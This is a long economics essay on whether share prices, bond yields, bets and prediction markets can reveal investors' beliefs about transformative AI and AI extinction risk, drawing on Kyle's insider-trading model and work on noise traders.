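The best reply to Chow and colleagues came from a commenter whose suggestion they had criticised. The commenter agreed with most of their points but proposed comparing semiconductor shares with the wider market. Changes in interest rates affect both, so the comparison removes much of the ambiguity about the discount rate. The commenter added that most chipmakers are listed and that private rivals would struggle to displace them. Nvidia's shares had risen about 161% in the year or so since the original suggestion.

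Comparing chipmakers' shares with the market works better than looking at the level of the market, but the comparison still depends partly on the discount rate, r. Suppose chipmakers' dividends grow by 4% a year and the market's by 2%. Per dollar of dividends, chip shares cost 1.67 times as much as the market if r is 7%, but only 1.5 times as much if r is 8%, because more of their dividends lie far in the future. There is also no baseline for judging how much of a share price reflects AI expectations. A commenter on the copy that Chow and colleagues posted on the discussion site LessWrong pointed out that anyone could see that Nvidia was worth $400 billion, but not what it would be worth if nobody expected an AI boom. And chipmakers profit when companies build data centres, whether or not transformative AI follows. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in Nvidia's shares to the release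 of new AI models.

Another LessWrong commenter thought share prices deserve more trust than interest rates, because fund managers make money by picking better shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. This is a fair point about extinction, but I think it is weaker for economic growth, because plenty of funds bet on interest rates.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared companies much more systematically. They took the 19,265 tasks that make up 923 American occupations and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT, or tools built on similar models, could make each one more efficient. By this measure, 40% of the work in white-collar jobs is exposed to AI, compared with 9% in blue-collar and service jobs. They then used millions of public staff profiles to work out the mix of occupations at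 each listed company. They sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying the most exposed fifth while betting against the least exposed fifth.

In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, this portfolio earned 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. The two groups had not clearly been diverging before the release, and the gap did not close afterwards. In the first version of their paper, from May 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues reported that the gap had passed 9% by the end of March. The abstract of the latest version still gives 5% for the two weeks after the release.

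The gap does not seem to arise simply because companies with exposed staff are the ones that sell AI products. It remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, left out the technology sector, or controlled for four measures of how far a company's products involve AI.

The gains seem to come from replacing workers. After the release, employers cut job postings by about 8% more for occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, and hourly wages in those occupations fell by 0.6%. The effect on share prices was 75% larger when AI could do the core tasks of a company's jobs, not just the secondary ones. Dessaint (2025) points out in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts, which suggests lower costs rather than growth. If shareholders gain what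 workers lose, shares in these companies are also a plausible hedge of the kind in Chen's model.

Modest expectations about AI could explain a gap of 5%. A company with $100 of sales and $10 of profit needs a lasting cost saving of only 50 cents to raise its profit by 5%, and its share price rises by the same proportion if r and g stay the same. The gap also doesn't measure AI's effect on share prices overall, since it could be 5% with both groups rising or both falling. It also comes from a single event. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for the market and standard risk factors, but other news in those two weeks may have favoured the same companies.

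### Growth expectations in data-centre spending

Wachter and Wachter studied technology companies' investment rather than their share prices. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast total for 2026 is $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company has issued formal guidance for that year.

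They assume that a company builds data centres until one more would only break even. The amount of equipment it wants is then proportional to how productive AI is, so a jump in spending reveals how large a jump in productivity its managers believe in. Let K be the value of the equipment before the boom and m the factor by which productivity rises. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 has to cover one year's wear on the old stock, the expansion to m times its size, and three years' wear on the new stock:

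spending / K = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m

With K at $620 billion and spending at $2,452 billion, m is about 2.7. This doesn't depend much on the guess for 2027, since m would still be 2.4 if spending stayed at the 2026 level. But m varies a lot between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

To get from there to economic growth, Wachter and Wachter add two possible further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance:

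| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the 5% follows from the spending. The higher figures depend on the two coin tosses, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. Even 58% over seven years is less than 7% a year, far below the 30% threshold for transformative AI.

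The spending is also evidence of what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which companies built for demand that never came. In a race where each company hopes to take most of the market, they can collectively build too much, but a company protecting a monopoly would build less than its beliefs justify. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* considers the spending a good measure of AI companies' beliefs, but the measure depends on assumptions about market power and the probability of further booms.

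For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter return to share prices. In May 2026 the dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price, which equals r − g in the formula at the start of this section. They take the 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7%, add 5% for the risk of holding shares, and round the total to 8%, which leaves long-run growth of about 7%. This estimate depends heavily on the 5%. If investors want only 3% for the risk, the same prices imply growth of 4.6%. Dividends per share can also grow faster than total profits, because companies buy back their own shares. Someone sure that dividends would grow by only 2% could explain the same prices equally well by concluding that investors will accept a real return of about 3% on shares, barely more than they get on inflation-linked bonds.

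## Bets that pay when money no longer matters

Even if short AI timelines should raise interest rates, rates will rise only if people trade or spend based on those timelines. Traders usually correct a wrong price because they profit when it adjusts. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, may have little use for that profit.

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, made this objection to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on the Effective Altruism Forum. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, and AGI for artificial general intelligence.) For the sake of argument, he granted that transformative AI would bring either extinction or explosive growth that most people share. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

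1. People bet in order to have more money later.
2. Money is worthless after extinction and worth very little in an age of abundance.
3. A bet on higher interest rates could pay off earlier, but only if many other people change their behaviour in time.
4. So a trader who expects either outcome has little reason to bet on it. He should consume more instead.
5. No single person can consume enough to move interest rates.

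Interest rates could therefore stay low until a large number of people save less, even if some traders know what is coming. Jakob thought it would take tens of millions of people, and compared rates to "a poll of upper middle class consumers in the US and EU".

The fifth premise is easy to check. Jakob estimated that the world saves between a quarter and a third of its output each year, which is at least $25 trillion. If a million people each consumed an extra $50,000 a year, saving would fall by $50 billion, or 0.2%.

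To support the third premise, Jakob imagined a machine that pays out $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. The $100 would be worthless by then, so nobody should buy the machine on the last day before AI arrives, nobody should buy it a day earlier to resell it, and so on back to the present. In a comment on Jakob's essay, Caleb Maresca used the same reasoning to argue the opposite. If yields will rise the day before AI arrives, traders should bet on the rise two days before, others should anticipate them three days before, and so on, until yields rise now. But his argument holds only if profits are still worth something after AI arrives.

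Such bets might still be worth making if AI brings abundance. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 14 times as rich, and with θ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth about 7% of what it is worth today. Maresca added that people may want to be richer than their neighbours however rich everyone is, and in Maresca's 2025 model, wealth matters more than ever because it determines each household's share of AI labour. Jakob replied that his opponents can't claim both that money will keep its value and that people will stop saving, because if money keeps its value, people have no reason to stop. This is too strong, because a fall to 7% would discourage saving without making profits worthless, though it would weaken a trader's motive considerably.

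Carl Shulman, another commenter, disagreed that nobody can profit from short timelines. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it by buying AI shares, which offered better returns than bets on interest rates. They also gave some weight to futures in which property rights survive. Jakob agreed and said his argument covered only the two extreme outcomes. If people with short timelines mostly buy shares, their views will have less effect on bond yields.

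### Profiting before the event

Chow and colleagues had already suggested that a trader could profit from either outcome by betting that real rates will rise and collecting once other investors agree. The simplest way to make this bet is a *short sale*, in which the trader borrows a bond, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less.

With continuous compounding, an inflation-linked bond that yields 3% and makes a single payment in 30 years costs 40.7 cents per dollar of that payment. The 3% is close to the yield in November 2026. If the yield rises to 6%, close to the 5.9% that Chow and colleagues' model gives under Ajeya Cotra's timelines, the price falls to 16.5 cents and a short seller gains 59% of the sale price. If the yield instead falls to 2%, the price rises to 54.9 cents and the short seller loses 35%.

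These figures assume that the yield moves immediately. Waiting costs money, since the short seller pays a fee to borrow the bond and has to leave collateral with his broker. If he puts up 50 cents of his own for every dollar of bonds sold, a fall in the yield to 2% loses him 70% of that money. The broker may then close the trade before yields rise, even if noise traders caused the fall.

Chow and colleagues used a rougher calculation to estimate that at least a trillion dollars was available. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, whose value would fall by about 4% for each percentage-point rise in yields. A three-point rise would therefore cost them about $2 trillion, slightly over half of it on bonds with more than ten years to run. Bondholders as a group would lose this amount, and no single trader could collect more than a small part of it.

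Ignoring fees, the short sale above breaks even if the yield has a 37% chance of rising to 6% and otherwise falls to 2%. But the trader should leave out of this calculation any futures in which everyone dies before yields move, because neither gains nor losses matter to him there. The table compares two traders who both put the chance of an AI upheaval at 55%.

| Outcome | Gain per $100 of bonds sold | Trader who expects little warning | Trader who expects ample warning |
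|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction before yields move | worthless | 40% | 15% |
| Yields rise to 6% in time to spend the profit | +$59 | 15% | 40% |
| No upheaval, and yields fall to 2% | −$35 | 45% | 45% |
| Average gain | | −$7 | +$8 |

A trader who expects ample warning of an upheaval should sell bonds short, while one who expects little warning should buy them. So an efficient market could keep yields low even if traders thought an upheaval quite likely, provided they expected little warning.

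Other investors will agree early enough only if AI alarms or excites them years before it transforms the world, and if they conclude that they should save less. Jakob noted that they might save more if they expect to lose their jobs and miss out on the new wealth. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay imagined that only about 3% of investors are persuaded, six years before the event. Large institutions might buy whatever bonds these investors sell, which would keep yields down. The early sellers could end up with an eight-figure fortune and three years of normal life to spend it.

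Joel Becker was more hopeful in a comment on Jakob's essay. He argued that someone who finds the evidence for short timelines convincing should expect others to be convinced too, and can publicise it after placing the bet. Chow and colleagues likewise argued that refusing the trade makes sense only for people who expect AI to take over practically overnight and are very sceptical of markets. But refusing can make sense even if the takeover is slower, because a short seller can hardly use his profits if investors change their minds six months before extinction.

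Commenters on the essay disagreed about how quickly the market reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic, the closest recent precedent. One thought it was slow, because a post on the same forum had raised the alarm on 26 January 2020 and share prices did not crash until 20 February. Another replied that 21 February was the first day when at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors had reacted as soon as there was solid evidence of international spread. Either way, the most alarmed observers were only a few weeks ahead of the market. That was long enough for some of them to make large profits, but unlike people betting on human extinction, they expected to live to spend the money.

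### Borrowing instead of trading

Someone who doubts that market prices will adjust in time can borrow money and spend it now. Chow and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If he borrows $10 at zero interest, he expects to repay $5 on average. He would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

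Borrowing will leave him poorer if the world survives, which limits how much he should borrow. Suppose he earns the same income in two periods, can borrow at zero interest and has θ = 1. If he puts the chance of extinction between the two periods at 50%, he should consume a third more in the first and a third less in the second. At 10%, he should consume only about 5% more in the first. Even fairly gloomy people would therefore change their spending by less than you might expect from their beliefs.

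Chow and colleagues propose spending the borrowed money on philanthropy, such as work on AI safety. A charitable foundation can usefully spend far more than a person can consume, so this could affect rates more. But few foundations or households can borrow as cheaply as the US government. Shulman said investors with short timelines liked cheap 30-year mortgages, but a mortgage requires a house as security and usually carries a higher interest rate than the Treasury pays.

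Shorting Treasury bonds would be as good as borrowing at the Treasury's own rate if the seller could spend the proceeds. He would have the money now and owe it later, when he expects money to be worthless. But the broker keeps the proceeds as collateral. Jakob's second premise therefore matters largely because brokers and lenders require security. People who already own long-term bonds can sell them and spend the money, but professional fund managers can't spend their clients' savings. Someone who wants to act on his beliefs can borrow instead of trading, but borrowing does much less to correct the price.

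### Whether bond traders think about transformative AI

Another commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay objected that prices reflect what traders think, and he suspected that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all". If he was right, low yields contain no information about when it will arrive.

Several people replied that too much money was at stake for traders to ignore the question, and that arguments about AI were already public. One thought some investors probably had an estimate for the next five or ten years but practically none had one for the next thirty. Another pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, some of whose staff follow these debates, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. Anyone there who wanted to make this bet a large part of their work would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

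If Jakob is right, the reply about money is weaker, because traders have little reason to research a question if they can't spend what they would earn from the answer. The two objections therefore reinforce each other, especially in the case of extinction.

The fall in yields around AI model releases suggests that bond traders pay attention to AI. But modest beliefs about AI could explain a fall of that size, so it is little evidence that traders have considered 30% growth or extinction.

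Bond market commentary from 2026 supports the same distinction. PIMCO's analysis and Seema Shah's comments, both mentioned earlier, were about AI's effects on an economy that still works more or less as it does now.

GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening*, a September 2026 editorial in a trade publication, mentioned an AI researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. By the formula in the section on interest rates, investors who believed the chance was 10% would require an extra 1.1 percentage points of yield on a ten-year bond. The editorial told bond investors to worry about government borrowing, inflation and oil at $108 a barrel rather than about losing control of AI. One editorial is not a survey of investors, but it suggests that by then people in the bond market had heard the argument about extinction, and that at least some of them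 had set it aside.

### Why extinction contracts trade near zero

The price of a contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out would not reveal the probability of extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect the dollar, so the contract is worth nothing to a buyer, however likely extinction is. In the pricing formula from the first section, the discount factor is zero exactly when the contract pays.

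Andrews and Farboodi note that economists normally rule out a zero discount factor, because it would let an investor get a chance of a future payment for free. Here the free chance is worth nothing to the investor, because the payment would come when money no longer matters. A contract that pays if humanity *survives* doesn't help either, because it pays in the same circumstances as a safe bond. The table uses the example from the first section, in which a one-year bond costs 0.90 when there is no danger of extinction.

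| Contract | Price with no danger of extinction | Price with a 20% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if humanity dies out | 0 | 0 |
| Pays 1 if humanity survives | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Safe bond | 0.90 | 0.72 |

An observer who reads the first two prices as odds would infer a zero chance of extinction in both columns. The fall from 0.90 to 0.72 does reflect the danger, but the bond's price falls by the same amount, and anything else that affects interest rates could also have caused that fall.

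Sellers push the price towards zero too, since someone who sells the contract for five cents keeps the money and never has to pay out. The price may stay slightly above zero because sellers have to tie up money as collateral, because buyers hope to resell at a higher price, or because the stakes aren't real. In September 2024, the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed two questions about AI wiping out humanity by around 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%, but both used play money, so nobody had risked real money at those prices. The main visible difference between the questions was that the 12% one would be cancelled in 2027.

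### Bets with payment in advance

Someone who expects doom can still benefit from a bet if they get the money first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a later bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, for $250 up front and $500 in 2030. The world counts as having survived if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

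It is tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom above 50%, since he has to repay twice what he received. But he also has the use of the money for 13 years. If he could otherwise borrow at a real rate r, he gains from the bet when the chance of doom is above

p = 1 − (100/200) × (1 + r)^13

| Real rate at which he could otherwise borrow | Chance of doom above which he gains |
|---|---|
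| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

Someone who would otherwise borrow at 6% after inflation should accept Caplan's money even if he is certain the world will survive. Colburn's threshold is higher than Yudkowsky's at any positive interest rate, because Colburn has to repay double after fewer years.

Paying in advance solves the problem of worthless winnings, but it turns these bets into unsecured loans. Ordinary lenders don't get repaid after extinction either, so a large market in such bets would mostly reproduce the market for unsecured credit. Its interest rates would be no easier to interpret, because they would reflect impatience, expected growth and the risk that borrowers don't repay, as well as the chance of extinction.

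The borrower also has to spend the money to benefit from it. If he saves it to repay Caplan, he has gained nothing when the world ends. The lender has to trust someone who expects never to repay, which is easier for $100 between two public figures than for $100 million between strangers. With stakes this small, the publicity may have been worth more to both than the money, so the bets show that the two sides disagree but give little evidence of how much.

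### Bets on warning signs

Another solution is to bet on something that would happen while money is still useful. Chow and colleagues suggested creating contracts on long-term GDP growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a private bet made in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet on its own.

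At these odds, the first group breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. An extra dollar would be worth a little less to people who had become 15% richer, and with θ = 1 this raises the break-even chance to about 22%. If the bet had required ten years of growth at 30%, people would be so rich by the time it paid that the break-even chance would be about 78%. A bet on an early sign of explosive growth therefore reveals much more than a bet on its final result. Still, this bet reflects the views of only five people, and the odds show only that one side put the chance above roughly a fifth and the other below.

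The equivalent for extinction would be a contract on a lesser disaster, such as an AI system causing a thousand deaths. Survivors could spend the winnings, so traders would have a reason to study the question. If the disaster also made people poorer, the contract would cost more than the disaster's probability alone would justify, like the slump contract in the first section.

The harder step is to estimate the chance of extinction from the chance of the lesser disaster. If the price implies a 10% chance of the lesser disaster, and extinction follows half of such disasters, the chance of extinction by this route is 5%. If governments respond by bringing AI under control, and extinction follows only one such disaster in fifty, the chance is 0.2%. The contract's price can't show which figure is closer to the truth, and it leaves out the chance of extinction without an earlier disaster.

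## How noise trading limits what a price reveals

Many bets on AI pay out while money is still useful, so traders have good reason to research them. But a price can't reveal everything they know. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explained why with a paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Suppose a fund could spend $1 million to find out what a company is worth. If the share price already reflects what the fund would learn, the fund can't earn its money back and shouldn't do the research. But if every fund skips the research, the price reflects no research, and the first fund to do some could make a large profit. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, so people who pay for information are compensated. They called this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

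Informed traders' profits have to come from somebody. If people traded only when they knew something, a buyer should wonder why the seller was willing to sell, and Dow and Gorton (2006) explain in *Noise Traders* that in most circumstances nobody would trade. Noise traders make trade possible because they lose on average to people who know more and make it hard for anyone to tell which orders reflect knowledge. Their trading hides information, but their losses also pay for gathering it, so more noise can make a price either less informative or more.

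### How much of a secret reaches the price

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much of an informed trader's knowledge ends up in the price. His simplest model has a single round of trading:

1. One informed trader learns an asset's true value, v. Everyone else knows only that v is normally distributed around p₀ with standard deviation σv.
2. He orders x shares, aiming for the highest average profit. A negative order is a sale.
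3. Noise traders order u shares in total. Their orders average zero, have a standard deviation of σu and are unrelated to v. The informed trader doesn't know u when he places his order.
4. A market maker sees only the total, y = x + u. Competition forces him to set the price equal to the value he expects given that total.

Suppose the market maker uses the rule p = p₀ + λy, where λ is the *price impact*, the amount by which each extra share ordered raises the price. The informed trader then expects a profit of

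(v − p₀ − λx) × x

If he buys one more share, he earns the difference between its value and its price but pays more for all the others. His best order is x = β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ). On average, this order moves the price halfway from p₀ to v.

The market maker knows that the informed trader reasons like this. His best estimate of v rises with total orders at the rate

λ = Cov(v, y)/Var(y) = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

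Multiplying out and using λβ = ½ gives λσu² = βσv²/2, which equals σv²/(4λ). The solution is

λ = σv/(2σu) and β = σu/σv

and the informed trader's average profit is σv²/(4λ) = σvσu/2, which is also what the noise traders lose.

Since β = σu/σv, the informed trader's orders have a standard deviation of σu, the same as the noise. Half of the variance in total orders therefore comes from information, however much noise there is, and seeing the price halves the variance of v. Informativeness, as measured in the first section, is always 0.5.

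For example, suppose a share is worth $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. If the informed trader learns that the share is worth $112, he orders 12,000 shares and expects to pay $106 per share and make $72,000. The actual price will be $110 if noise traders buy 8,000 shares and $102 if they sell 8,000. If they sell 20,000, the price falls to $96, even though the only person who knows the share's value is buying.

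| Standard deviation of noise orders | Price impact of 1,000 shares | Informed order when v = $112 | Average informed profit | Variance removed by the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 shares | $1.00 | 6,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 shares | $0.50 | 12,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 shares | $0.25 | 24,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

When there is more noise trading, a large order is weaker evidence of informed trading, so the market maker moves the price less in response and the informed trader orders more. These two responses cancel the effect of the noise on the price.

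### What the result depends on

The cancellation works only if both sides know how much noise to expect. Suppose noise orders double in size and nobody notices. The informed trader still orders 1,000 shares for every dollar of mispricing, so his orders make up a fifth of the variance in total orders, and the price removes 20% of the uncertainty instead of half. A steady level of noise in AI shares may therefore do little harm, while a sudden craze hides a lot of information.

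The figure of one half also depends on there being a single round of trading. With several rounds, the informed trader spreads his orders out and the price reveals more each time. *Is Kyle's equilibrium model stable?* (Çetin and Larsen, 2023) gives the informed trader's strategy for three rounds, and its numbers imply that the price has removed 22% of the variance after the first round, 46% after the second and 73% after the third. In Kyle's continuous-trading model, the price equals the true value by the end of trading.

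That outcome may be hard to reach. Çetin and Larsen suppose that the informed trader starts with a slightly wrong strategy, and that he and the market maker then take turns adjusting to each other. They return to Kyle's solution if there are only one or two rounds of trading, but can drift away from it if there are three or more. In one example, an error in the tenth decimal place of the noise variance is enough to cause the drift.

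Kyle's model also assumes that values follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a small chance of an enormous change. Friedrich and Teichmann (2020), in *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model*, trained two neural networks to play the informed trader and the market maker. With normal distributions, the networks learned Kyle's strategies. When the distribution of values was strongly skewed, both strategies became nonlinear near the average value, so purchases and sales no longer had the same price impact.

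When the informed trader also had to pay a fee of 1 per share, and the asset's value had a standard deviation of 2, he did not trade if the value was within about 1 of its average. Trading costs can therefore keep small discoveries out of the price. If AI research changed a fund's estimate of a bond's value by less than the cost of trading it, the fund would not profit from trading, so the price would not move.

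For AI, the model's most important assumption is that the informed trader knows the asset's true value. If he has only an imperfect estimate, the price reveals half of what he knows. Suppose that the best available research removes 10% of the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive, and that an asset's value depends only on that date. The price in the one-round model would then remove 5%. Even a very liquid market full of clever people couldn't remove more than 10% if nobody knew more than the research shows.

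### Traders who dislike risk

Kyle points out that his result would fail if the informed trader were risk-averse. More noise lets the trader hide larger orders, but he would have to hold a larger and riskier position to take advantage of it.

Noise does more damage in models in the tradition of Grossman and Stiglitz, where many small informed traders dislike risk and ignore their own effect on the price. Let s be the estimate of the value that research provides, and R the variance that remains even after the research. Each informed trader buys (s − p)/(aR) shares, where a measures risk aversion. If there are M of them, an observer who sees the price can work out only the sum s + (aR/M) × u, so the share of the variance in s that the price removes is

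Var(s) / (Var(s) + (aR/M)² × σu²)

If M stays the same, more noise always lowers this share. When the two terms in the denominator are equal, observing the price removes half of the variance in s. If the standard deviation of the noise then doubles, observing the price removes only a fifth of the variance. Unlike Kyle's trader, the informed traders don't increase their orders to match the noise, because the extra risk deters them.

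### When traders have to buy information

In practice, the number of informed traders isn't fixed. More noise makes information more profitable, so more people pay for it.

A trader in the risk-averse model can buy the research at a cost c, or save the money and learn what he can from the price. Research is worth more to him if the price leaves him very uncertain. Traders therefore keep buying it until the two choices are equally good, which in the standard version of the model happens when

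Var(v | p) = e^(2ac) × R

The amount of noise doesn't appear in this condition. As long as some traders buy the research and others don't, how much the price reveals depends on the cost and quality of the information and on traders' risk aversion.

Suppose a fund that researches an asset removes 75% of the variance in its estimate of the asset's value. When 100 funds do this research, someone who sees only the price can remove half as much, 37.5%. If noise trading then doubles and no more funds do the research, seeing the price removes only 15%. But the added noise makes research more profitable, so more funds do it. Once 200 funds do, seeing the price removes 37.5% again.

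In Kyle's model, noise can even make the price more informative. If M traders all know the value and compete with one another, a short calculation shows that the price removes M/(M + 1) of the variance and that each trader earns σvσu/((M + 1)√M) on average. Take the share from the earlier example and suppose that learning its value costs $30,000:

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Traders who buy the information | Variance removed by the price |
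|---|---|---|
| 5,000 shares | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 shares | 1 | 50% |
| 20,000 shares | 2 | 67% |
| 40,000 shares | 4 | 80% |

With the least noise, even a single informed trader would earn only $25,000, so nobody buys the information and the price reveals nothing.

A lot of uninformed trading in AI shares therefore doesn't show that their prices are uninformative, because the profits from trading against it may fund careful research into AI companies. But traders will pay only for information they can profit from before they have to close their positions, which favours research into next quarter's chip sales over research into what AI will do in the 2040s.

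### The risk that a wrong price gets worse

Kyle's informed trader can wait until everyone learns the true value, but many real traders have to sell earlier, at whatever price other people will pay. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) isolates this danger in a model where the asset itself has no risk.

Two assets pay the same fixed dividend, r, for ever. Investors can always exchange a unit of the first for one unit of consumption. A unit of the second should also be worth exactly 1, but its supply is fixed, so its price depends on what investors will pay. People buy assets when young and sell them to the next generation when old. A fraction n of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge the next price by a random amount z. If these mistakes average zero and have a standard deviation of σz, the price is

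p = 1 + nz/(1 + r) − an²σz² / (r(1 + r)²)

The second term is the effect of noise traders' current mood. The third is a permanent discount for uncertainty about the next generation's mood.

When r = 5%, a = 2, σz = 0.1 and half the investors are noise traders, the price averages 0.91 and typically differs from that average by about 0.05. An investor who buys at 0.91 knows that the asset is worth 1, but he will have to sell it to people who may pay 0.86 or 0.96. His return is only about half a percentage point higher than on the safe asset, so he buys too little to push the price up to 1. Investors who could hold the asset forever would collect the dividends instead of selling, and De Long and colleagues find that prices get closer to true values as investors' horizons get longer.

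A 30-year inflation-linked bond is a fairly close example. Its real payments are almost certain for someone who holds it to maturity, but its price next year depends on the mood and needs of other investors. A trader who sells such bonds short because he expects AI to raise interest rates faces the opposite risk, since he loses money if other investors push the price up.

Clients can shorten a trader's horizon further, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in a 1997 paper on the limits of arbitrage. Suppose a fund manager pays $80 for an asset that he correctly believes is worth $100, and noise traders then push the price down to $60. He should buy more, because his expected gain has risen from a quarter to two thirds. But his clients see that he has lost 25% of their money. If they withdraw all of it, he has to sell at $60, which pushes the price down further. He then takes a 25% loss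 on an asset that would have earned him 25% if he could have kept it.

A manager who foresees this may avoid the trade even if he is sure he is right. If he bets in 2026 on an economic upheaval in 2035, he has to get through about nine annual reviews first.

### Why noise traders survive

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from true values have to buy high and sell low, so they lose money to better-informed traders and eventually leave the market.

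Some noise traders get a benefit in return for their losses, though. Dow and Gorton mention people who have to sell because they have lost their jobs, and investors who trade to insure themselves against a risk. These investors may accept a small average loss much as a homeowner accepts the cost of fire insurance. Dow and Gorton doubt that insurance explains much trading in individual shares, which have close substitutes, but they find it more plausible for stock indexes and for the risk of changes in bond yields. Long-term government bonds, the assets that matter most for Chow and colleagues' argument, may therefore have a lasting supply of noise traders who are acting sensibly.

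Noise traders can also lose other people's money. In an earlier model by Dow and Gorton, fund managers who have learned nothing trade anyway, to convince their clients that they have learned something. This trading loses the clients money but makes it cheaper for other investors to insure themselves. Those investors then insure themselves more, and their extra trades can fund more informed trading.

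It is harder to explain why traders who are simply mistaken would survive, but De Long and colleagues argue that their mistakes can be profitable. Noise traders who are usually too optimistic own more of the risky asset than other investors, so they collect more of the extra return it pays for its risk, even though their own changes of mood created that risk. But they also tend to buy when other noise traders are buying and the price is high, which lowers their returns. They can earn more than sensible investors if they are moderately optimistic on average, but not if they are wildly optimistic or pessimistic. In this model, people who are somewhat too excited about AI shares could do well for a long time, but people who are too gloomy could not.

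Noise traders may not survive even if they earn a higher average return. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that these returns are also riskier, so most noise traders could end up poor while a few become extremely rich. In an extension of the model, new investors choose between the two groups' strategies. Noise traders can persist or even take over if new investors copy whichever group earned more recently, but they die out if new investors take proper account of risk. Accounting for risk is wiser, but De Long and colleagues think many people mistake a risky strategy's high returns for skill. New noise traders may also keep arriving, regardless of how earlier ones fared.

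I think Friedman's objection is weakest for questions about AI timelines and AI risk. Losses can drive out traders who misjudge quarterly earnings, because results are published four times a year, but nobody has yet lost money by being wrong about how AI will affect interest rates in the 2040s.

### Measuring informativeness

Kyle's one-round model gives an informativeness of 0.5, while Dávila and Parlatore estimated a median of 0.02 for American shares (see the first section). But their estimate measures how much prices reveal about the next period's earnings, which nobody knows perfectly in advance, whereas Kyle's informed trader knows the asset's value exactly.

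An outside observer may also learn less from a price than the traders do. In one of Dávila and Parlatore's models, investors trade partly to insure themselves, and their insurance needs tend to rise and fall together. Each investor can therefore use his own needs to guess how much of a price change came from other people's, but an economist who sees only the price can't. Anyone who tries to infer AI timelines from bond yields alone has the same disadvantage.

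Informativeness also varies between companies. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) reports that Dávila and Parlatore's 2025 version finds higher informativeness for large companies whose shares trade often, and for companies with more institutional owners and more analysts. Other studies it cites find that share prices have become more informative since the 1960s, especially for large, fast-growing companies. The biggest AI companies are large and fast-growing, so the figure for the median share probably understates how much their prices reveal about their earnings.

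Kadan and Manela measured how much money informed traders can make, which in Kyle's model equals what noise traders lose. A noise trader loses whenever his own purchase pushes up the price he pays, so his losses are the sum of price changes multiplied by noise orders. Nobody can observe noise orders separately. But informed traders spread their orders smoothly over time to avoid attention, so minute-to-minute jumps in total orders come almost entirely from noise. Kadan and Manela therefore multiplied price changes by total orders instead.

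This method becomes more accurate as the measurement intervals get shorter. In the one-round example above, it would give an average of $100,000, twice what noise traders actually lose, because half of the variance in orders comes from the informed trader. Kadan and Manela used one-minute intervals for 8,300 American stocks from September 2003 to December 2024.

Kadan and Manela estimate that information about the average stock, in a company worth about $10 billion, is worth $13,700 a day, or $3.5 million a year, to all informed traders together. Across the whole market, information is worth 0.04% of the value of all shares each year. Investors spend far more than that trying to beat the market. The extra cost of active investing, compared with holding every share, averaged 0.67% a year between 1980 and 2006 and 0.50% over the period Kadan and Manela studied. For every $10,000 of shares,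 investors spend about $50 a year pursuing information worth about $4.

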